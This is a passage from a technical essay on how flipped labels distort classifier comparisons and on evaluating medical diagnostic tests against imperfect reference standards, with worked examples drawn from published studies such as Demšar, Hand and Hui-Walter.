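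The worst method, though it looks the most careful, divides each noisy set's difference by 0.4 and then gives all twelve sets equal weight. The division correctly turns 0.8 points back into 2, but it also makes the chance error 2.5 times as large, so the four corrected figures are too unreliable to count as much as the other eight. Correcting the noisy sets is fine if they then get a small weight, in proportion to (1 − 2ρ)², which is equivalent to the weighting in the third row.

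All of these methods assume that a point of accuracy means the same thing on every data set and that ridge's true lead is the same everywhere, as it is here by construction.

### Wins, ranks and the standard tests

Researchers who distrust that assumption often use tests that consider only which classifier won on each data set, or the order of the differences. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) reviewed such tests and recommended a set that has become standard. These tests treat each data set as one observation, so a comparison on twelve data sets has a sample size of twelve, however many items each set contains. Demšar requires only that the score on each data set be a reliable estimate of the classifier's performance there, and flipped test labels make that estimate less reliable.

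The simplest of these tests is the sign test, which counts wins. With twelve data sets, a classifier needs at least ten wins to be significantly better at the 5% level. On average, ridge is ahead of the SVM on all twelve, but with a fresh sample of test items it would win each clean set about 99% of the time and each noisy one about 80% of the time. It would therefore usually lose or tie at least one of the four noisy sets, but it would still reach ten wins about 95% of the time.

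The Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which Demšar prefers for two classifiers, also uses the size of the differences. It ranks them from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of each classifier's wins. When the SVM wins a noisy set by luck, the margin is usually small and gets a low rank, so the win has less effect on the result. If the SVM won three noisy sets with the ranks 1, 2 and 4, its sum would be 7, well under the critical value of 13 for twelve data sets, and ridge would be significantly better. The sign test would not show a significant difference, since ridge would have only nine wins.

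For three or more classifiers, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks the classifiers on each data set and compares their average ranks. If it finds a difference, the Nemenyi test shows which pairs differ. With three classifiers and twelve data sets, two average ranks must differ by at least 0.96. If ridge is first, the SVM second and LASSO third on every set, neighbouring average ranks differ by 1, which is barely enough. If the SVM instead beats ridge on one set by chance, the difference between them falls to 0.83, and the test no longer finds a difference between them. If LASSO always came last, ridge would beat the SVM on all twelve sets about 84% of the time with correct labels, and about 36% of the time with flipped labels in four of the sets.

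Dropping the four noisy data sets doesn't help here. With the remaining eight, the Nemenyi test requires a difference of 1.17 in average rank, but classifiers in adjacent places differ by only 1 even if they rank in the same order on every data set. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* proposes more powerful procedures for comparing every pair.

Some researchers count only the wins that are significant on their own data set, reasoning that the others may be luck. Demšar found this practice in between 4% and 16% of the relevant papers at a leading machine-learning conference in each year from 1999 to 2003, and argues against it. If one algorithm beat another on all of a thousand data sets, luck would not be a reasonable explanation, even if no single win were significant. Flipped labels make the practice worse. In the example, ridge would win significantly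 on about five of the eight clean sets and, on average, on fewer than one of the four noisy ones, so it would get credit for about five wins out of twelve although it is better on all twelve.

In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) object that the signed-ranks test treats the measured differences as equally uncertain, although some data sets give much more precise results than others. That objection applies only partly here, because the measured difference has the same standard error, 0.89 points, on a noisy set as on a clean one. The flips instead reduce the expected difference from 2 points to 0.8. Weighting data sets by the precision of their measured differences would therefore give the noisy sets as much weight as the clean ones.

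### A flipped data set can look like a hard one

The researcher has to know which data sets have noisy labels before dropping or weighting them. A high error rate isn't enough to identify them, because a data set with correct labels can also be hard if its features don't contain enough information to determine the class.

Suppose a bank's data set records which customers defaulted on a loan, and 30% of the customers with a certain profile are labeled "defaulted". Two different situations could produce the same data. Clerks may have entered the wrong outcome for 30% of these customers when none of them defaulted. Or every label may be right, and 30% defaulted because of illness or a lost job, which the bank's features don't cover.

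In general, the features and recorded labels alone cannot show whether labels were flipped at random. If an item with given features truly belongs to the positive class with probability η, flipping labels at random with probability ρ changes the probability of a positive label to ρ + (1 − 2ρ)η. A data set with no flips, in which the true probability equalled that expression for every item, would have the same distribution of features and recorded labels, so neither more items of the same kind nor a better classifier can distinguish the two.

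For the noisy sets in the example, the measured error rates of 34% for ridge and 34.8% for the SVM limit ρ to between 0 and 34%. If ρ is 0, ridge's true error rate is 34% and it leads the SVM by 0.8 points. If ρ is 34%, ridge makes no errors and leads by 2.5 points. Ridge is ahead in both cases, but its lead is about three times as large in the second.

To get further, the researcher needs an assumption or some extra information. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) assumes that neither class is a mixture of the other class and something else. Roughly, this means that each class has some items that could not belong to the other, or that come arbitrarily close to this. The probabilities of the recorded labels on those items then reveal the flip rates. If the probability of a positive label ranges from 30% to 70% across all items, the flip rate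 must be 30%.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that this assumption always yields the solution with the most label noise compatible with the data. The method would therefore treat a data set that is hard to predict as one with flipped labels. If the bank's labels were all correct but no customer's default was certain, the method would still estimate that some labels were wrong, and correcting for them would overstate every gap between classifiers.

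The assumption is easier to defend when the researcher knows how the labels arise. Blanchard and colleagues wanted to tell neutrons from gamma rays by the shape of the pulses they cause in a detector. Nobody can collect a pure sample of neutron pulses, because the nuclear fission that produces neutrons also produces gamma rays. Some pulses labeled as neutrons can therefore be expected to come from gamma rays, though measuring the particles' time of flight reduces the share of wrong labels.

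When flip rates depend on the class, it can be impossible to find the best classifier. Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, prove that the recorded data determine it only if there are exactly two classes and they are equally common. In that case, the best classifier labels an item positive if its probability of a positive recorded label is above the overall share of positive recorded labels. For any other class proportions, different pairs of flip rates fit the data equally well but put the boundary in different places, even if the researcher knows the true proportions. In their simulation with 35% of items in one class, a method that only rebalanced the recorded classes performed worse than one trained on true labels, no matter how much data it got.

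Flip rates may be hard to estimate even under assumptions that make them identifiable in principle. *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (2019) proves a limit on how fast any method can learn. The proof constructs pairs of situations that have different flip rates but are difficult to tell apart using data with flipped labels. A method that picks the wrong situation misclassifies many items.

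Labelling the same items twice is a more direct solution. If all the labels are correct, a second independent labelling agrees with the first on every item, however hard the class is to predict from the features. If each label has a 30% chance of being wrong, the two labellings disagree on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the items. With 200 items labelled twice, a researcher would expect 84 disagreements and could estimate ρ to within about 4 points. An audit sample serves the same purpose if its labels are reliable. Paying for repeated labels is therefore a good way to measure label noise, though a poor way to rank two classifiers. If both labellers make the same mistakes, for example because a blurred X-ray misleads both, they agree on wrong labels and the estimate of ρ is too low.

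Labellers can also give a probability instead of a class. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) uses such probabilities to estimate the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach. If a labeller gives an item a 70% chance of being positive, the best possible answer is wrong 30% of the time, and the estimate is the average of these error rates over all items. Errors in the probabilities bias the estimate. For an item that is really 50–50, labellers who answer 40% and 60% both imply an error of 40%, when the true figure is 50%. The paper also gives a corrected estimator without this bias. If the estimate for a noisy set came out at 5% while every classifier measured 34% or worse, it would be reasonable to suspect wrong labels.

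### A model with a flip rate for each data set

A Bayesian model can combine the twelve data sets without requiring the researcher to decide which ones are noisy. Williams describes a hierarchical version of McNemar's test that serves as a starting point, and the flip rate is an addition to it. For data set i, let n be the number of items on which ridge and the SVM differ, and b the number of those on which ridge agrees with the recorded label. The model has three parts:

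- θᵢ, the probability that ridge is truly right when the two differ, comes from a Beta distribution that all the data sets share. Its mean expresses the general difference between the methods, and its spread shows how much the difference varies between data sets.
- ρᵢ, the flip rate of data set i, has its own prior distribution between 0 and ½.
- bᵢ follows a binomial distribution with nᵢ trials and probability ρᵢ + (1 − 2ρᵢ)θᵢ.

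In the example, θ is 50/80 = 0.625 on every data set. The probability in the last line is 0.625 on the clean sets and 0.55 on the noisy ones. Fitting the model means finding which values of all these quantities are plausible given the counts.

The counts are weak evidence about the flip rate of any single data set. Suppose the researcher knows from the clean sets that θ is 0.625, and wonders whether a set with a split of 44 to 36 has no flips or 30% flips. The split is about 2.6 times as likely with flips as without. A researcher who initially considered the two possibilities equally likely would now put the probability of flips at 72%. One who started at 5%, because the set came from a trusted source, would only go up to 12%, so the prior matters much more here than the data.

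It can also express knowledge that connects data sets. If the same firm labelled all four noisy sets, either they all have flips or none of them do. Four splits of 44 to 36 are then about 43 times as likely with flips as without, and the sceptic's probability of flips rises from 5% to 69%.

This inference assumes the difference is shared across data sets. If θ can vary freely from set to set, a data set that suits the SVM explains a small lead just as well as flipped labels do, and the counts provide no evidence of flips. Repeated labels are much stronger evidence, since 84 disagreements among 200 double-labelled items would rule out a flip rate near zero, whatever the prior.

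The model of Corani and colleagues has no flip rates. It gives each data set its own true difference and its own uncertainty, and draws the true differences from a Student distribution, which tolerates a few outlying data sets. The priors on the spreads hardly matter. When Corani and colleagues lowered the upper limit of one of them from 1,000 to 100 times the average observed standard deviation, the results stayed the same. Priors on flip rates do affect the results, because more test items don't make the flip rate any clearer.

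The model also pulls the estimates for individual data sets towards each other, which reduces their average error. On the twelve sets, it would pull the clean sets' 2 points and the noisy sets' 0.8 towards a common value of about 1.6. This would make the clean sets' estimates worse, because the model treats the mislabelled sets as evidence that the methods are similar.

Flipped labels also interfere with the region of practical equivalence in such models. Corani and colleagues consider two classifiers equivalent if their accuracies differ by less than 1 point. Ridge's true lead of 2 points is outside this region, but its measured lead of 0.8 on a noisy set is inside. With 100,000 noisy test items, the model would give a probability of about 99% that the two classifiers are practically equivalent. The researcher would also have to shrink the region to 0.4 points either way.

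### Can label errors swamp a small difference?

The choice of 1 point is based partly on an argument by the statistician David Hand in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006). He observed that simple methods achieve most of the possible gain in accuracy. On ten randomly chosen data sets, linear discriminant analysis achieved at least 85% of the best published method's improvement over always guessing the same class. Hand argued that problems the usual comparison ignores may outweigh the small remaining gains. Populations change, the sample may not be representative, and somebody may redefine the classes, for example by counting a customer as a defaulter after four months of arrears instead of three.

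Unsuspected label errors are another of these problems. Hand shows that random flips pull the odds of belonging to a class towards 1. This does no harm when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, because the boundary is then at odds of exactly 1, which flips don't change. But if a false alarm is so much worse than a miss that the classifier should raise an alarm only at odds of at least 4 to 1, flips cause misses. With 5% of labels flipped, items with true odds of 5 to 1 appear to have odds of 4 to 1, so the classifier misses items with true odds between 4 and 5 to 1. With 30% flipped, the apparent odds never exceed 2.3 to 1, so it never raises an alarm. A better method wouldn't help until somebody noticed the flips.

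Jerome Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, agreed that such problems deserve more attention but did not agree that progress was an illusion. He preferred to compare error rates by their ratio. In one of Hand's ten data sets, the linear method had an error rate of 8.3%, nearly six times the best method's 1.4%. He pointed out that if a program that reads postcodes makes twice as many errors, it costs the post office twice as much to deal with the misdirected mail.

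In the twelve-set example, where the classes are equally common, random flips change Friedman's ratio but not Hand's measure. Guessing has an error rate of 50%, so on the clean sets LASSO achieves 35 of ridge's 40 points of improvement over guessing, or 87.5%. On the noisy sets it achieves 14 of 16 points, which is also 87.5%, because the flips shrink both improvements by the same factor. Friedman's ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.06. Hand's measure is more robust to random flips, even if Friedman's better reflects the consequences of errors. If the noisy sets had no flips and were simply hard, a ratio of 1.06 would be correct.

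Friedman also regarded label errors as a familiar problem, already addressed by loss functions that give less weight to extreme items. Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, replied that these functions help people who suspect errors, whereas he was concerned about those who don't. He added that statistical significance doesn't help if the data come from the wrong distribution. Robert Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, accepted that small gains can be outweighed by other effects but gave an exception. His cost curves plot a classifier's expected cost for every combination of error costs and class proportions, so a researcher can identify the conditions under which a small advantage is real without knowing which conditions will apply.

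The example supports Hand on some points. As with classifiers A and B earlier, a slightly wrong guess at the flip rate can shift the estimated error rates by more than the gap between them, but it changes the gap much less. So with enough items, random flips heavily distort the error rates but preserve the classifiers' ranking.

Errors that favour one classifier are more dangerous because they can reverse the ranking. Wrong labels on ten of the 50 items that only ridge gets right would produce a tie. A label error rate of 1% can therefore erase a 2-point lead, and collecting more items with the same kind of error won't restore it.

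Real differences between linear methods may well be smaller than those in this example. Wainer (2016), in *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets*, found almost identical average ranks for a linear SVM (6.15) and for logistic regression with mixed LASSO and ridge penalties (6.16). He treated differences of less than 1.1 points as irrelevant, because a good classifier's error rate typically changed by that much when he swapped the training and test halves of the data. This limit is probably too high for a paired comparison, since some of that change comes from an easier or harder test half, which affects both classifiers alike.

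### Flipping the training labels too

So far the flipped labels have affected only the scoring. In practice, the same clerks or sensors usually label both the training and test data, so suppose that 30% of the training labels in the four noisy sets are also wrong. Each method's true error rate then rises by an amount that depends on the number of features and the penalty. For illustration, suppose ridge rises from 10% to 12%, the SVM from 12% to 18% and LASSO from 15% to 17%. The SVM's larger increase is in line with the linear SVM's poor results on the cattle data.

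| Error rate | Ridge | SVM | LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, on the eight clean sets | 10% | 12% | 15% |
| True, on the four noisy sets | 12% | 18% | 17% |
| Measured on the four noisy sets | 34.8% | 37.2% | 36.8% |
| Measured, average of all twelve | 18.3% | 20.4% | 22.3% |

Ridge now leads the SVM by 2.4 points on the noisy sets, compared with 2 points on the clean ones. The flipped training labels have tripled its true lead to 6 points, but the flipped test labels reduce the measured lead to 2.4, so a researcher who looked only at the measured gaps would see nothing unusual about the noisy sets. The SVM and LASSO have swapped places there, but this is hard to notice in the twelve-set average, where the SVM still leads LASSO by almost 2 points.

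The best way to pool the sets also changes. Suppose ridge and the SVM now differ on 140 items in each noisy set and ridge is right on 100 of them. After the test flips, the expected split is 82 to 58. Raw pooling of all twelve sets and weighting by 1 − 2ρ both give a z-score of 7.4, while dropping the noisy sets still gives 6.3. Weighting no longer has an advantage because it is the best choice only when the true lead is the same in every set. The hierarchical model has the same problem, and its θ would have to depend on the flip rate of the training labels.

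The outcome also depends on which method suffers most from flipped training labels. Friedman mentions a common suggestion that the SVM's hinge loss is more robust to wrong labels than squared error, which is the opposite of what the illustration assumes. The suggestion makes sense when a few extreme items have wrong labels, since squared error gives them a lot of weight. It doesn't fit the results on random flips, which on average only rescale ridge's scores. But with few training items and a weak penalty, ridge could suffer more. If its error rate on the noisy sets rose to 18% and the SVM's only to 14%, the SVM would be better there by 4 points, but the measured gap would be only 1.6 points. Ridge would win on eight data sets and the SVM on four, which is too close for the sign test to find a significant difference. The average measured error over all twelve sets would be 19.1% for ridge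 and 19.9% for the SVM.

Which method is better then depends on the training labels. Judging by the eight clean sets, ridge is the better choice when clean training labels are available. If the training labels will be as bad as those in the four noisy sets, the results on those sets are the relevant ones, and the SVM is the better choice. Relabelling the test items in the noisy sets, without changing the training labels, would make the comparison there much more precise.

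## Medical tests judged against an imperfect reference test

In the twelve-set example, a researcher who doubted the labels could pay somebody to relabel some items. Doctors often cannot do this, because establishing for certain whether a patient has a disease may cost too much or put the patient at risk. They usually score a new test against the best existing test, called the reference standard. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined error-free standard.

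A diagnostic test is a classifier with two classes, ill and healthy, and the reference test's result serves as the recorded label. Sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, so a test with a sensitivity of 96% has a miss rate of 4%. Specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative, so a test with a specificity of 84% has a false-alarm rate of 16%. Prevalence is the share of people who are ill.

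The reference test's miss rate is the label flip rate for ill people, and its false-alarm rate is the flip rate for healthy people. The two rates are seldom equal. For example, an older test may miss many early cases but rarely give a healthy person a positive result, so it labels many ill people as healthy but almost no healthy people as ill. Such class-dependent flips can cause two tests to be ranked in the wrong order.

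### How the better test gets the worse score

Suppose 500 of 1,000 people are ill. Test A misses 4% of the ill and gives a false alarm for 16% of the healthy, which makes 20 + 80 = 100 errors, or 10%. Test B misses 18% and gives a false alarm for 6%, which makes 90 + 30 = 120 errors, or 12%. The reference test never gives a false alarm but misses 30% of the ill, so it records 150 of them as healthy.

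Of the 350 ill people the reference test finds, A misses 14 and B misses 63. Of the 150 it overlooks, A finds 144 and B finds 123, but these all count as false alarms. Including the real false alarms (80 for A and 30 for B), the measured errors are 14 + 144 + 80 = 238 for A and 63 + 123 + 30 = 216 for B. The measured error rates are 23.8% and 21.6%, so B looks better.

In general, if π is the prevalence, ρ₊ the flip rate for ill people and ρ₋ the flip rate for healthy people, and if the errors are independent, the measured error rate is

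πρ₊ + (1 − π)ρ₋ + π(1 − 2ρ₊) × miss rate + (1 − π)(1 − 2ρ₋) × false-alarm rate

The first two terms are the same for every test. The other two weight misses and false alarms separately, and the weights equal π and 1 − π only if there are no flips. In the example, flips cut the weight of a miss from 0.5 to 0.2 and leave the weight of a false alarm at 0.5, so the measured error rate understates the benefit of A's low miss rate. The measured order of these two tests reverses once the reference misses more than one ill person in seven. If it missed more than half of them, the weight of a miss would be negative, and missing more patients would lower a new test's measured error rate. When the two flip rates are equal, both weights shrink by the same factor and the formula becomes the one for random flips.

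The reference's errors also distort the specificities in this example. A's measured sensitivity is still 96%, because everyone recorded as ill is ill. But its measured specificity is only 65.5%, because 224 of the 650 people recorded as healthy test positive, and B's is 76.5% instead of 94%. A reference that misses patients makes new tests appear to give too many false positives, while false positives in the reference make new tests appear to miss too many patients.

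### Balanced error and AUC

Balanced error, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, keeps the two tests in the right order. Test A's measured miss rate is 4% and its measured false-alarm rate is 34.5%, which average 19.2%. Test B's measured rates are 18% and 23.5%, which average 20.8%.

To see why, let u be the share of recorded positives who are really healthy, and v the share of recorded negatives who are really ill. With independent errors, the ill people in either recorded group behave like ill people in general, and so do the healthy. Therefore

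measured miss rate = (1 − u) × miss rate + u × (1 − false-alarm rate)

measured false-alarm rate = (1 − v) × false-alarm rate + v × (1 − miss rate)

In the sum of the two lines, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate both have the factor 1 − u − v. Halving the sum gives

measured balanced error = (1 − u − v) × balanced error + (u + v)/2

The measured value is a linear function of the true one, with the same slope for every test. The slope is positive whenever the two flip rates, u and v, add up to less than 1. In the example, u is 0 and v is 150/650, so the slope is 0.77, and the true gap of 2 points between A and B is measured as 1.5 points.

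Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove this relation and trace the version for class-dependent flips back to 1998. They also show that, among weighted sums of the two error rates, only multiples of balanced error have such a relation under every mixture of the two classes.

The AUC is the probability that a test scores a random ill person above a random healthy one, with ties counting one half. It obeys the same formula, which can be shown by drawing one person at random from each recorded class. With probability (1 − u)(1 − v), the recorded positive is ill and the recorded negative is healthy, and the recorded positive scores higher with probability AUC. With probability uv, the two are swapped, and the recorded positive scores higher with probability 1 − AUC. Otherwise both are ill or both are healthy,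 and the probability is one half. Adding these up gives (1 − u − v) × AUC + (u + v)/2. Under the flips in the example, true AUCs of 0.90 and 0.85 would be measured as 0.81 and 0.77.

Even with this protection, label errors can greatly shrink the measured gap between classifiers when one class is rare. If a fifth of the test labels in the cattle study had been flipped, the slope would have been only 0.13, because so few of the recorded carriers would have been real ones. The balanced errors of LASSO and the linear SVM, 12% and 50%, would then have been measured as 45% and 50%. Chance variation could hide that 5-point gap much more easily than the true 38-point gap.

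The protection also applies only to the ranking by balanced error, which may not be the ranking that matters. In a population where 2% are ill, A's true error rate would be 15.8% and B's 6.2%, because nearly everybody is healthy and A raises more false alarms. A would still have the lower balanced error. Whether a clinic should prefer A depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm.

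Training to minimise balanced error also needs care, because learning programs usually minimise a smooth stand-in for the error count. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) shows that the stand-in adds terms that can change the best solution. These terms are constant only if the losses for a score and for its negative always add up to the same number. The "unhinged" loss has this property, but the hinge loss used in SVMs does not.

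In *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) estimate the lowest balanced error that any classifier could reach on a data set. The true value is unknown for real data, so they test an estimator by flipping some labels on purpose and checking whether the estimate changes by as much as the formula predicts.

### Picking a classifier by its accuracy on flipped labels

A theorem seems to support the common practice of comparing classifiers by ordinary accuracy. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, assume that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class, that in every class the correct label is more likely than any single wrong one, and that the classifiers considered include a perfect one. The perfect classifier then has the highest expected accuracy on the recorded labels,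 which is 1 minus the overall flip rate, and any classifier whose measured accuracy approaches that maximum has a true accuracy approaching 100%.

The theorem doesn't establish how two imperfect classifiers compare. In the example, both flip rates are below one half, so the assumptions about flips hold, and a perfect test would have a measured error rate of 15%. Chen and colleagues bound a classifier's true error rate by the gap between its measured error rate and that of a perfect test, divided by the smallest difference between the probabilities of a correct and a wrong label, here 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The gap is 8.8 points for A and 6.6 for B, so A's true error rate is at most 22% and B's at most 16.5%. The true error rates, 10% for A and 12% for B, are within these limits, but B has the lower limit even though A is more accurate.

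The third assumption is also doubtful in medicine. Chen and colleagues say it fails only in "a trivial case", where the features don't determine the class, but symptoms and blood values often leave doubt about whether a patient is ill. Suppose 60% of patients with certain symptoms are ill. The best guess for all of them is "ill", but a reference test that misses 30% of the ill and makes no other errors records only 42% of them as ill, so a program that calls them all healthy scores better than one that calls them all ill. The same happens with this reference test for every group in which between 50% and 71% are ill.

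Toner and Storkey (2024) prove in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* that the classifier with the best measured accuracy is guaranteed to be the truly best one, for any set of classifiers and any data, only if the flips are random, all wrong labels are equally likely, and the correct label is still the most likely. For any other kind of flip, there is some set of classifiers in which a worse classifier has the best measured accuracy.

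The experimental results look better than the theory suggests. Chen and colleagues trained neural networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after flipping some of the labels. They saved the network at different stages of training and chose the version with the highest accuracy on 5,000 held-out images, some of whose labels were also flipped. With 40% of labels flipped evenly, the chosen version had a true accuracy of 90.1%, compared with 74.2% for the final version. When the flips swapped similar classes, such as deer recorded as horses, the chosen version reached 89.1% and the final version 79.5%.

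They also compared clean and noisy labels directly on Clothing1M, a million photographs of clothes with natural label errors. The version chosen with 14,000 clean labels had an accuracy of 69.0%, and the one chosen with 14,000 noisy labels had 69.1%. In both cases the last version was only about 1 point less accurate than the chosen one, so even a poor way of choosing could not have lost much accuracy.

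Toner and Storkey ran a larger comparison, with ten data sets and six loss functions. They stopped training when accuracy on held-out data had not improved for ten passes through the training data, measuring that accuracy with either clean or flipped labels. Flipped labels did as well as clean ones in 93% of the settings, by a generous criterion that counts overlapping uncertainty ranges as a match. In one setting the accuracies were 53.9% with flipped labels and 75.1% with clean ones, and the ranges overlap because the first figure varied by 28 points between runs.

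In the same paper, choosing the depth of a decision tree by measured accuracy worked badly. When 42% of labels were flipped from one class to a particular other class, the depth with the best measured accuracy had a true accuracy 18 percentage points below the best depth's. Toner and Storkey don't consider the success with neural networks fully explained. One possible explanation is that successive versions of one network tend to get better or worse on all classes together, whereas tests A and B trade one kind of error for the other. If so, these results are weak evidence about comparisons between different methods.

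### When the reference's error rates are known

Someone who knows how often the reference errs can undo the flips. The simplest case is the prevalence, for which Rogan and Gladen published a formula in 1978. The reference is positive for ill people at a rate equal to its sensitivity and for healthy people at a rate equal to its false-alarm rate, so

prevalence = (share of positives − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

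If the sensitivity is 1 − ρ and the false-alarm rate is ρ, the right-hand side becomes the earlier formula for recovering a true error rate from a measured one. The same correction applies when the imperfect reference is a language model that grades answers.

*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) applies a corresponding correction for sensitivity and specificity to a study of 261 patients with HIV. The new test was cytology, which examines sampled cells for a precancerous condition of the anus, and the reference was a punch biopsy. Cytology was positive for 62 patients, 40 of whom had a positive biopsy, and negative for 199, 22 of whom had a positive biopsy. If the biopsy is assumed to be always correct, cytology has a sensitivity of 40/62, or 65%, and a specificity of 177/199, or 89%.

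According to earlier research, the biopsy had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 91%. The formula for prevalence, applied to all 261 patients, gives (62/261 − 0.09)/0.65 = 22.7% ill, or 59.2 patients. Applied to only the 62 patients with positive cytology, it gives 53.0 ill. The corrected sensitivity of cytology is therefore 53.0/59.2, or 89%. A similar calculation for the healthy patients gives a specificity of 96%. Cytology looked mediocre mostly because about 18 of the 62 people with a positive biopsy were healthy.

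The corrected sensitivity depends on the biopsy's specificity but not on its sensitivity, and a small error in that specificity greatly affects the result.

| Assumed specificity of biopsy | Corrected sensitivity of cytology |
|---|---|
| 88% | 106% |
| 89% | 100% |
| 91% | 89% |
| 93% | 82% |
| 95% | 75% |
| 100% | 65% |

The published 95% interval for the corrected sensitivity, 79% to 95%, is too narrow. It would be correct for a proportion of 89% among 62 patients whose disease status was certain. It leaves out the uncertainty in the 91%, which could by itself move the estimate across that whole range.

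In simulations, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that this correction gave estimates close to the true values when the errors were independent, except at a prevalence below 10% or above 90%, where it could produce impossible values. At a prevalence of 1%, the denominator was so often near zero that the average estimated sensitivity was about five trillion.

They also tested a method attributed to Brenner, which moved the sensitivity of cytology the wrong way, to 50%. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* suggests this may be because Umemneku Chikere and colleagues misread Brenner's equations. In that interpretation, the equations start from the true rates and predict the rates that would be measured against a faulty reference, so applying them to measured rates adds the distortion a second time.

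Evaluators of AI systems have adopted the correction. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* tests a program that looks for strokes on head scans, with radiologists' consensus as the reference. It repeats the correction for a grid of possible radiologist error rates, and then for 50,000 random draws of those rates. It discards any draw that implies a negative number of patients and reports the share that remains, since a low share suggests that the assumed error rates don't fit the data. Showing results for many possible error rates is more honest than reporting a single corrected figure.

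### Two tests, two populations and no perfect reference

Often nobody knows the reference test's error rates. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate them by giving both tests to people from two populations. The same method also estimates the new test's error rates and the prevalence of the disease in each population.

If everybody in one population takes two tests, the results fall into four groups: positive on both, on the first only, on the second only, or on neither. The four shares add up to 1, so they supply only three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns, which are the prevalence and the two error rates of each test. *Interferon-gamma release assay for the diagnosis of latent tuberculosis infection* makes up for the missing information with assumptions about plausible values, expressed as prior distributions. A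 second population adds three numbers and only one unknown, its prevalence, provided that the tests have the same error rates in both populations. That gives six equations for six unknowns.

Hui and Walter used results of two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, from a school district in the southern United States and a sanatorium in Missouri.

| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
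|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Mantoux only | 4 | 31 |
| Tine only | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |
| Total | 555 | 1,322 |

They solved the equations by maximum likelihood, but the answer can also be worked out by hand. Let J be a test's sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate. In any population, the share of people who test positive is the false-alarm rate plus the prevalence times J. So if the prevalences in two populations differ by d, the shares testing positive differ by d × J. The share testing positive on the Mantoux test rises from 0.032 in the school district to 0.694 in the sanatorium, a difference of 0.662. On the Tine test it rises from 0.041 to 0.699, a difference of 0.657.

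The second input is how often the tests agree. If the tests were unrelated, the share of people positive on both would equal the product of the shares positive on each. The actual share is higher because both tests respond to the same disease. If their errors are independent, the excess is π(1 − π) times both tests' values of J, where π is the prevalence. The excess is 0.0239 in the school district and 0.1856 in the sanatorium.

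Dividing each excess by the product of the two rises, 0.435, cancels both values of J and leaves π(1 − π)/d². Call the results r₁ = 0.055 and r₂ = 0.426. They are two equations in the two prevalences, and solving them gives

d = 1/√(1 + (r₂ − r₁)² + 2(r₁ + r₂)) = 0.690

The prevalences add up to 1 − (r₂ − r₁)d = 0.744, so they are 2.7% and 71.7%. For the Mantoux test, J is 0.662/0.690 = 0.959. Its false-alarm rate is 0.032 − 0.027 × 0.959, or 0.7% when computed from unrounded values, and its miss rate is 3.4%. The Tine test has a false-alarm rate of 1.6% and a miss rate of 3.1%. All of these match the published estimates.

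(The negative square root gives a second solution, in which ill and healthy people trade places and both tests are worse than chance. The data fit it equally well. Hui and Walter rule it out by assuming that the established test is of some use.)

If a researcher had treated the Mantoux test as perfect, the Tine test could at best have tied with it. The Tine test's false-alarm rate would also have appeared to be 1.7% in the school district and 9.2% in the sanatorium, where 37 of the 404 people with a negative Mantoux were positive on the Tine. Under the model, about 31 of those 37 had tuberculosis that the Mantoux test missed. When both tests are treated as fallible, they perform about equally well. Their miss rates differ by 0.3 percentage points and their false-alarm rates by 0.9, and the standard errors of the four estimates are between 0.4 and 0.7 points.

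Hui and Walter checked their estimated miss rates against 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of them and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the estimates. These patients came from the same study as the sanatorium results, though, so the check may not be independent. Hui and Walter also acknowledge that a much simpler method works on these data. It treats the Mantoux test as perfect and estimates the Tine test's false-alarm rate in the school district, which gives 1.7%, and its miss rate in the sanatorium, which gives 3.4%. This works because hardly anybody in the school district is ill and most people in the sanatorium are. Hui and Walter's model is more useful when no such extreme populations are available.

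The method works only if prevalence differs between the populations. If the prevalences were the same, both rises would be zero and the calculation would divide by zero. If they differ only slightly, the estimates are unstable. Even under good conditions, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* finds that precise estimates need large samples, and it suggests a pilot study with a better reference test to reduce the uncertainty.

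The assumption that error rates carry over from one population to the other is also fragile. Lunn and Johnson (1978), in *Comparison of the tine and Mantoux tuberculin tests*, gave both tests to 307 people in Britain. The Mantoux test was positive for 59% of them and the Tine test for 3.9%, with a further 15.5% doubtful. The American figures gave no reason to expect such a gap, since the two tests were positive almost equally often there. Error rates also depend on the criteria for a positive reading, so Hui and Walter had to reclassify the school results by the sanatorium's criteria before combining the two. With six equations for six unknowns, no equation is left over to test whether such assumptions hold.

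### Tests that err together

The assumption that the tests make independent errors causes the most trouble. Hui and Walter consider it reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The Mantoux and Tine tests are both skin tests that rely on a hardened swelling on the arm, so an infected person whose skin reacts weakly could easily be negative on both.

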